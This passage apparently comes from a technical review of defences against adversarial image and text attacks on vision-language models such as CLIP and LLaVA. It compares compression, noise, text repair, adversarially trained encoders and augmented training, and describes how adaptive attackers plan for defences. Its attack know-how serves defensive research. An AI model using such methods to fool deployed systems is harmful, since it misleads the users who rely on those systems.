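A perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so the simplest defence is to disturb those values. JPEG compression does this by discarding fine detail, and bit-depth reduction does it by rounding pixel values to fewer levels, such as multiples of 8. If an attack raises a value from 120 to 122, rounding returns it to 120. But if the attack raises a value from 123 to 125, rounding gives 120 for the original image and 128 for the altered one, so a difference of two levels becomes eight. A change of two levels crosses a rounding boundary about a quarter of the time, so rounding breaks up the perturbation's pattern but leaves its average size at two levels.

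Ren and colleagues tested both defences on Flickr30K retrieval, with ALBEF as the surrogate and the transformer version of CLIP as the target. The attacks could change each pixel value by 2/255 and replace one word. These are the success rates for finding a caption:

| Attack | No defence (%) | JPEG (%) | Fewer bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.39 | 32.64 | 33.01 |
| DRA | 36.69 | 34.60 | 34.97 |
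| SA-AET | 37.81 | 37.06 | 35.71 |
| SimVLA | 52.52 | 49.69 | 50.67 |

Neither defence lowered any attack's success rate by as much as three points. Ren and colleagues suggest that distorting pixels does little against attacks on the match between image and text. A simpler explanation is that most of the success on this target comes from the replaced word, which JPEG compression can't restore. Compression might still help a VQA system that receives an altered photograph with the user's own question, but this test can't show that.

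Malik and colleagues had much better results with random noise, which they added to each image before passing the image to LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder. Without noise, their strongest attack reduced the model's VQA accuracy to zero. Adding noise raised accuracy under attack to about the level of models with robust encoders and hardly changed accuracy on clean images.

The noise moved the features of altered images much more than those of clean ones, and it brought them closer to the clean features, raising their cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. Malik and colleagues think that a clean photograph sits in a broad region of CLIP's feature space where nearby points have much the same meaning, while an attack pushes it into an unstable region outside. In their most robust assistant, the features of altered images were already close to the clean ones, so there was little for noise to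 correct.

### Checking the text

Ren and colleagues also tested two text defences, both of which assume that the defender knows which word the attacker changed. Replacing that word with a random string lowered SGA's success rate from 32.39% to 30.31%, and deleting it lowered the rate to 27.85%. The image defences had slightly raised it.

These are best cases, since a real defender would first have to find the wrong word. Even so, removing it left most of the attack's success intact, probably because that doesn't bring back the right word. If an attack has turned "A pizza on a wooden table" into "A cake on a wooden table", deleting "cake" leaves a caption that fits any photograph of a wooden table.

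A developer can also change the prompt. Malik and colleagues told the assistant that the image might be, or certainly was, adversarial. In other tests, they put random characters or sentences before the request. Earlier work had found that such prompts helped against a weaker attack. In captioning tests with the stronger attack, however, they made little difference to the assistant that used ordinary CLIP.

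### How TeCoA and FARE train an encoder

Adversarial training attacks the model while it is learning. For model weights $\theta$, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, x + \delta)\Big]$$

The inner part runs PGD on each training image to find a harmful perturbation $\delta$. The outer part then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. TeCoA and FARE both train CLIP's image encoder this way on ImageNet, but with different losses.

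TeCoA, from 2022, uses the names of the classes. If $t_y$ is the text for the correct class, its loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(E(x+\delta),\, T(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(E(x+\delta),\, T(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

The attack pushes the pizza photograph away from "a photo of a pizza", and training pulls it back.

FARE, from 2024, uses no text or labels. It keeps a frozen copy $E_0$ of the original CLIP encoder and trains the new encoder $E$ with the loss

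$$\big\lVert E(x+\delta) - E_0(x) \big\rVert_2^2$$

Suppose the original encoder maps a clean photograph to (1, 0), and the new encoder maps an attacked version of it to (0.6, 0.8). The loss is the squared distance between these points, $0.4^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.8$, and training reduces it. The attack budget includes leaving the photograph unchanged, so the clean photograph's loss can't exceed the worst case. Lowering the worst case therefore also keeps clean images near their original positions.

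The loss used to train an image encoder affects which details it protects for question answering. TeCoA's loss is low as long as a picture of a pizza matches "pizza" clearly better than the other class names, so it doesn't protect details such as the number of slices. FARE's loss keeps the encoder's output close to the original CLIP embedding, which protects whatever details that embedding recorded. This closeness also lets a developer swap FARE into an assistant built around CLIP, but Malik and colleagues argue that it limits how robust an encoder can become.

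### Robust encoders in multimodal assistants

In work published in June 2026, Malik and colleagues tested this by training versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with different vision encoders. Sim-CLIP, like FARE, stays close to CLIP's embeddings. ViT-B/16 is a classifier trained adversarially on ImageNet alone. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained adversarially from the start on web-scale image-text pairs, without the later ImageNet training that the AdvXL encoders received. It has the same architecture and size as the CLIP encoder in the comparison.

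The attacks had full access to each assistant. The basic one ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, against one correct answer. The stronger one tried several correct answers and then attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. These are VQAv2 accuracies on 500 images, at a budget of 8/255:

| Vision encoder | Clean (%) | Basic attack (%) | Stronger attack (%) |
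|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.46 | 26.34 | 0 |
| FARE | 67.10 | 35.72 | 19.12 |
| Sim-CLIP | 65.08 | 36.14 | 21.76 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained | 57.90 | 25.66 | 13.18 |
| AdvXL-G | 67.50 | 39.50 | 32.36 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 72.38 | 45.26 | 37.60 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, assistant also trained adversarially | 67.64 | 46.54 | 42.78 |

FARE lowered clean accuracy by eight points, while AdvXLCLIP-L lowered it by three and kept almost twice as much accuracy under the stronger attack. Malik and colleagues conclude that training on image-text pairs is the critical factor and that scale alone is not enough. The poor result for ViT-B/16 doesn't establish this, because that encoder is smaller and saw much less data. The comparison with AdvXL-G is better evidence, since AdvXLCLIP-L did better than AdvXL-G without the extra training on labelled photographs.

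Adversarially trained encoders reduce accuracy more when the assistant has to read text in an image. On clean TextVQA images, accuracy was 42.86% with CLIP, 38.98% with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.0% with FARE and 9.80% with ViT-B/16. Adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore small differences between pixels, and the letters on a distant sign consist of such differences.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. On VQAv2, AdvXLCLIP-L loses 3.1 points on clean images and gains 37.6 under the stronger attack, so it gives more correct answers overall once about 8% of images are attacked this way. For FARE, the threshold is about 30%. Few systems face that many attacks, but a deliberately caused error may do much more harm than an ordinary one.

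The last row of the table shows the result of continuing adversarial training inside the assistant, with the encoder frozen and the adapter and language model trained on attacked images. This works only if the encoder is already robust. With ordinary CLIP, the same procedure lowered clean accuracy to 48.96% and left accuracy under the stronger attack at 1.10%. Updating the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder as well reduced accuracy under attack from 42.78% to 39.18%.

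Adding a robust encoder alongside an ordinary one doesn't help either, because the attacker can exploit the weaker encoder. In a separate set of fully fine-tuned assistants, combining AdvXL-G with CLIP gave 76.26% on clean images but only 30.20% under the basic attack, less than CLIP alone (33.82%).

Robust encoders did very well against transferred images, losing less than six points of VQAv2 accuracy in the earlier comparison of encoder families. Malik and colleagues also tried a harder transfer attack, with five surrogate encoders and a budget of 16/255. They asked each assistant to describe 100 attacked photographs rather than answer questions about them, and GPT-4 judged whether each description identified the main object. The two AdvXLCLIP assistants were right 10 to 12 percentage points more often than the closest robust competitors.

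### Why robust encoders looked worse in retrieval

In tests by Ren and colleagues, robust encoders seem to make retrieval easier to attack. The older attacks all have higher success rates on the two robust models, FARE and TeCoA, than on ordinary CLIP. SimVLA's reported success rate is 52.52% on ordinary CLIP, 52.20% on FARE and 64.60% on TeCoA.

The rates for ordinary CLIP and those for TeCoA and FARE come from the same test set but probably have different denominators. The CLIP rates are consistent with dividing by 815, the number of images out of 1,000 for which CLIP ranked a correct caption first before the attack. SimVLA's 52.52%, for example, is 428/815. The TeCoA and FARE rates are all exact multiples of 0.1%, as they would be after dividing by all 1,000 images, so they seem to be error rates that include images the models already got wrong before the attack.

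Ordinary CLIP's rates can be put on the same footing by adding its 18.5% of clean errors, assuming that those images stay wrong after the attack:

| Attack | Ordinary CLIP, reported (%) | Ordinary CLIP, all errors (%) | FARE (%) | TeCoA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.39 | 44.9 | 41.60 | 58.00 |
| DRA | 36.69 | 48.4 | 38.20 | 53.70 |
| SA-AET | 37.81 | 49.3 | 38.60 | 53.10 |
| SimVLA | 52.52 | 61.3 | 52.20 | 64.60 |

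On this measure, FARE makes fewer errors than ordinary CLIP under every attack. TeCoA still makes more than ordinary CLIP, perhaps because training on class names has damaged its ability to match full captions. Its error rate on clean images would show whether this is the reason.

The altered word probably explains much of the remaining attack success. Making the image encoder robust doesn't change the text encoder, and a caption about a cake doesn't match a photograph of a pizza in any model. The ranking of the attacks fits this explanation too. SGA is weaker than DRA and SA-AET on ordinary CLIP but stronger than both on FARE and TeCoA, and it drew more "mismatch" replies from GPT-5.5 than they did. These results are therefore poor evidence about a VQA system whose users type their own questions.

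### Training on altered images and questions

The idea of training VQA models on both altered images and altered questions goes back to *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2020). The paper used BUTD, a standard baseline at the time that is now outdated. In BUTD, an object detector extracts features from up to 100 image regions, and the model uses them to answer questions.

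Training went as follows:

1. Translate each question into French and Portuguese and back into English, and keep the paraphrase closest in meaning.
2. Use two signed gradient steps to alter the region features, once for the original question and once for the paraphrase.
3. Combine the two altered sets of features with the two questions. This gives four extra examples with the same answer.
4. Train on these together with the original example for five of the 25 epochs, and use only clean examples before and after.

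The table gives accuracy on VQAv2's validation questions:

| Test | Ordinary training (%) | With altered examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.32 | 65.16 |
| Altered image features | 30.83 | 44.57 |
| Paraphrased question | 54.03 | 63.18 |
| Both | 22.09 | 43.64 |
| Stronger attack on image features | 18.05 | 22.64 |

Clean accuracy rose, whereas robust encoders had lowered it in LLaVA. This is probably because training used a weak attack and ended with epochs on clean data; Tang and colleagues found that stronger attacks during training gave lower clean accuracy. The weak attack also limited the protection. Accuracy improved by almost 14 points against the attack used in training, but by less than five against one with six steps and a larger perturbation budget. Both attacks altered the detector's features directly, which someone who uploads a photograph can't do.

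The improvement on paraphrases is more relevant to transfer because Tang and colleagues produced the paraphrases without using the model under attack. Four people checked 100 of the paraphrases and on average judged 84% to mean the same as the original.

The same experiment shows a problem with defending a system by rewording each question and raising an alarm if the answer changes. When questions were paraphrased, BUTD changed its answer to 36.72% of them before the extra training and 18.8% after it. A system this inconsistent would often raise false alarms. Current assistants are probably more consistent, but a developer would have to measure this before relying on the check.

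*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, from the conference NeurIPS in 2025, compares retraining CLIP's image encoder, its text encoder and both. The task was to recognise hateful memes, not to answer questions. CLIP's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 75.00 without an attack. With both the image and the text altered, the scores were:

| Retrained part | One-step attack (FGSM) | PGD |
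|---|---|---|
| None | 62.60 | 61.12 |
| Image encoder | 62.12 | 71.76 |
| Text encoder | 64.13 | 70.80 |
| Both | 69.89 | 71.39 |

Retraining both encoders was clearly best against the one-step attack, but against PGD it did no better than retraining the image encoder alone. With both encoders retrained, scores stayed below 75.00 under both attacks, short of the complete recovery claimed in the abstract. Images and text were about equally vulnerable to PGD in this test, with a score of 62.34 when only the image was altered and 62.29 when only the text was, contrary to the abstract's claim that images are weaker.

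### When the model also explains its answer

Some VQA models give a reason along with the answer, which could help a user notice a mistake. Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* that small changes to the input can make the reason wrong too. In one example, a model should answer yes to the question "Is this at an event?" about a photograph of people in costume. When the researchers changed "event" to "invitational", the model answered no, "because there are no people in the picture".

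The text attack uses BERT-Attack and keeps only altered questions with a sentence similarity of at least 0.8 to the original. The image attack removes a whole object that appears in the human explanation but not in the question or answer, then fills the gap with an image generator. In one case, the model correctly answered that a pond was not the ocean, but changed its answer after the attack removed a dog from the water.

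On VQA-X, a dataset with human explanations, accuracy was 70.1% after object removal and 72.6% after the older image attack SSP. Explanations also scored lower after object removal, but this is harder to interpret. The attack removes something the human explanation mentions, so even a perfect explanation of the new picture would differ from the human one.

To mitigate attacks, Yeh and colleagues had GPT-4o write a short statement of background knowledge for each question, and fine-tuned the question-answering model to use it. For the costume photograph, GPT-4o wrote that events are organised gatherings of people, and the fine-tuned model then gave the right answer and a sensible reason. They report that explanations became more consistent under the text attack. They did not apply the method to the image attack.

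The statement about events seems to come from the original question, since the altered one contained only "invitational". Yeh and colleagues give another example, where knowledge about dresses from the original question helps with a question about a gown. A deployed system would have only the altered question. Generating the knowledge from that question would be a fairer test, and it might still work, because a language model may well generate the fact that an invitational is an event.

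### Attackers who plan for the defence

An attacker who expects a defence can account for it when computing the attack. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the loss over many noisy copies of the image, a method called expectation over transformation. Attacks that use data augmentation already do something similar on the surrogate. If the defence is JPEG compression, the attacker could include an approximation of the compression when computing the attack.

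Malik and colleagues tried this against their noise defence, using a range of noise that covered the defender's. Noise still helped considerably. But they say that the protection doesn't extend to an attacker with full access who adapts to the defence in every respect, and they recommend noise only as a practical black-box measure. The other tests differ in how far the attack took the defence into account:

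| Defence | Task | Did the attack plan for it? |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, fewer bits | Retrieval | No |
| Replacing or deleting the altered word | Retrieval | No |
| Random noise | VQA, captioning | Partly |
| Robust encoders in LLaVA | VQA, captioning | Yes, with full access |
| BUTD trained on altered examples | VQA | Yes for image features, no for paraphrases |
| Added knowledge | VQA with explanations | No |

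The best way to attack a system with a robust encoder is to identify the encoder and make the adversarial images on it, which is often possible because many are public. Images made on the ordinary CLIP assistant hardly affected the FARE assistant, but images made on the FARE assistant itself cut its accuracy by about two thirds. A developer who uses a public robust encoder should therefore expect a loss closer to the second result once an attacker has identified it.
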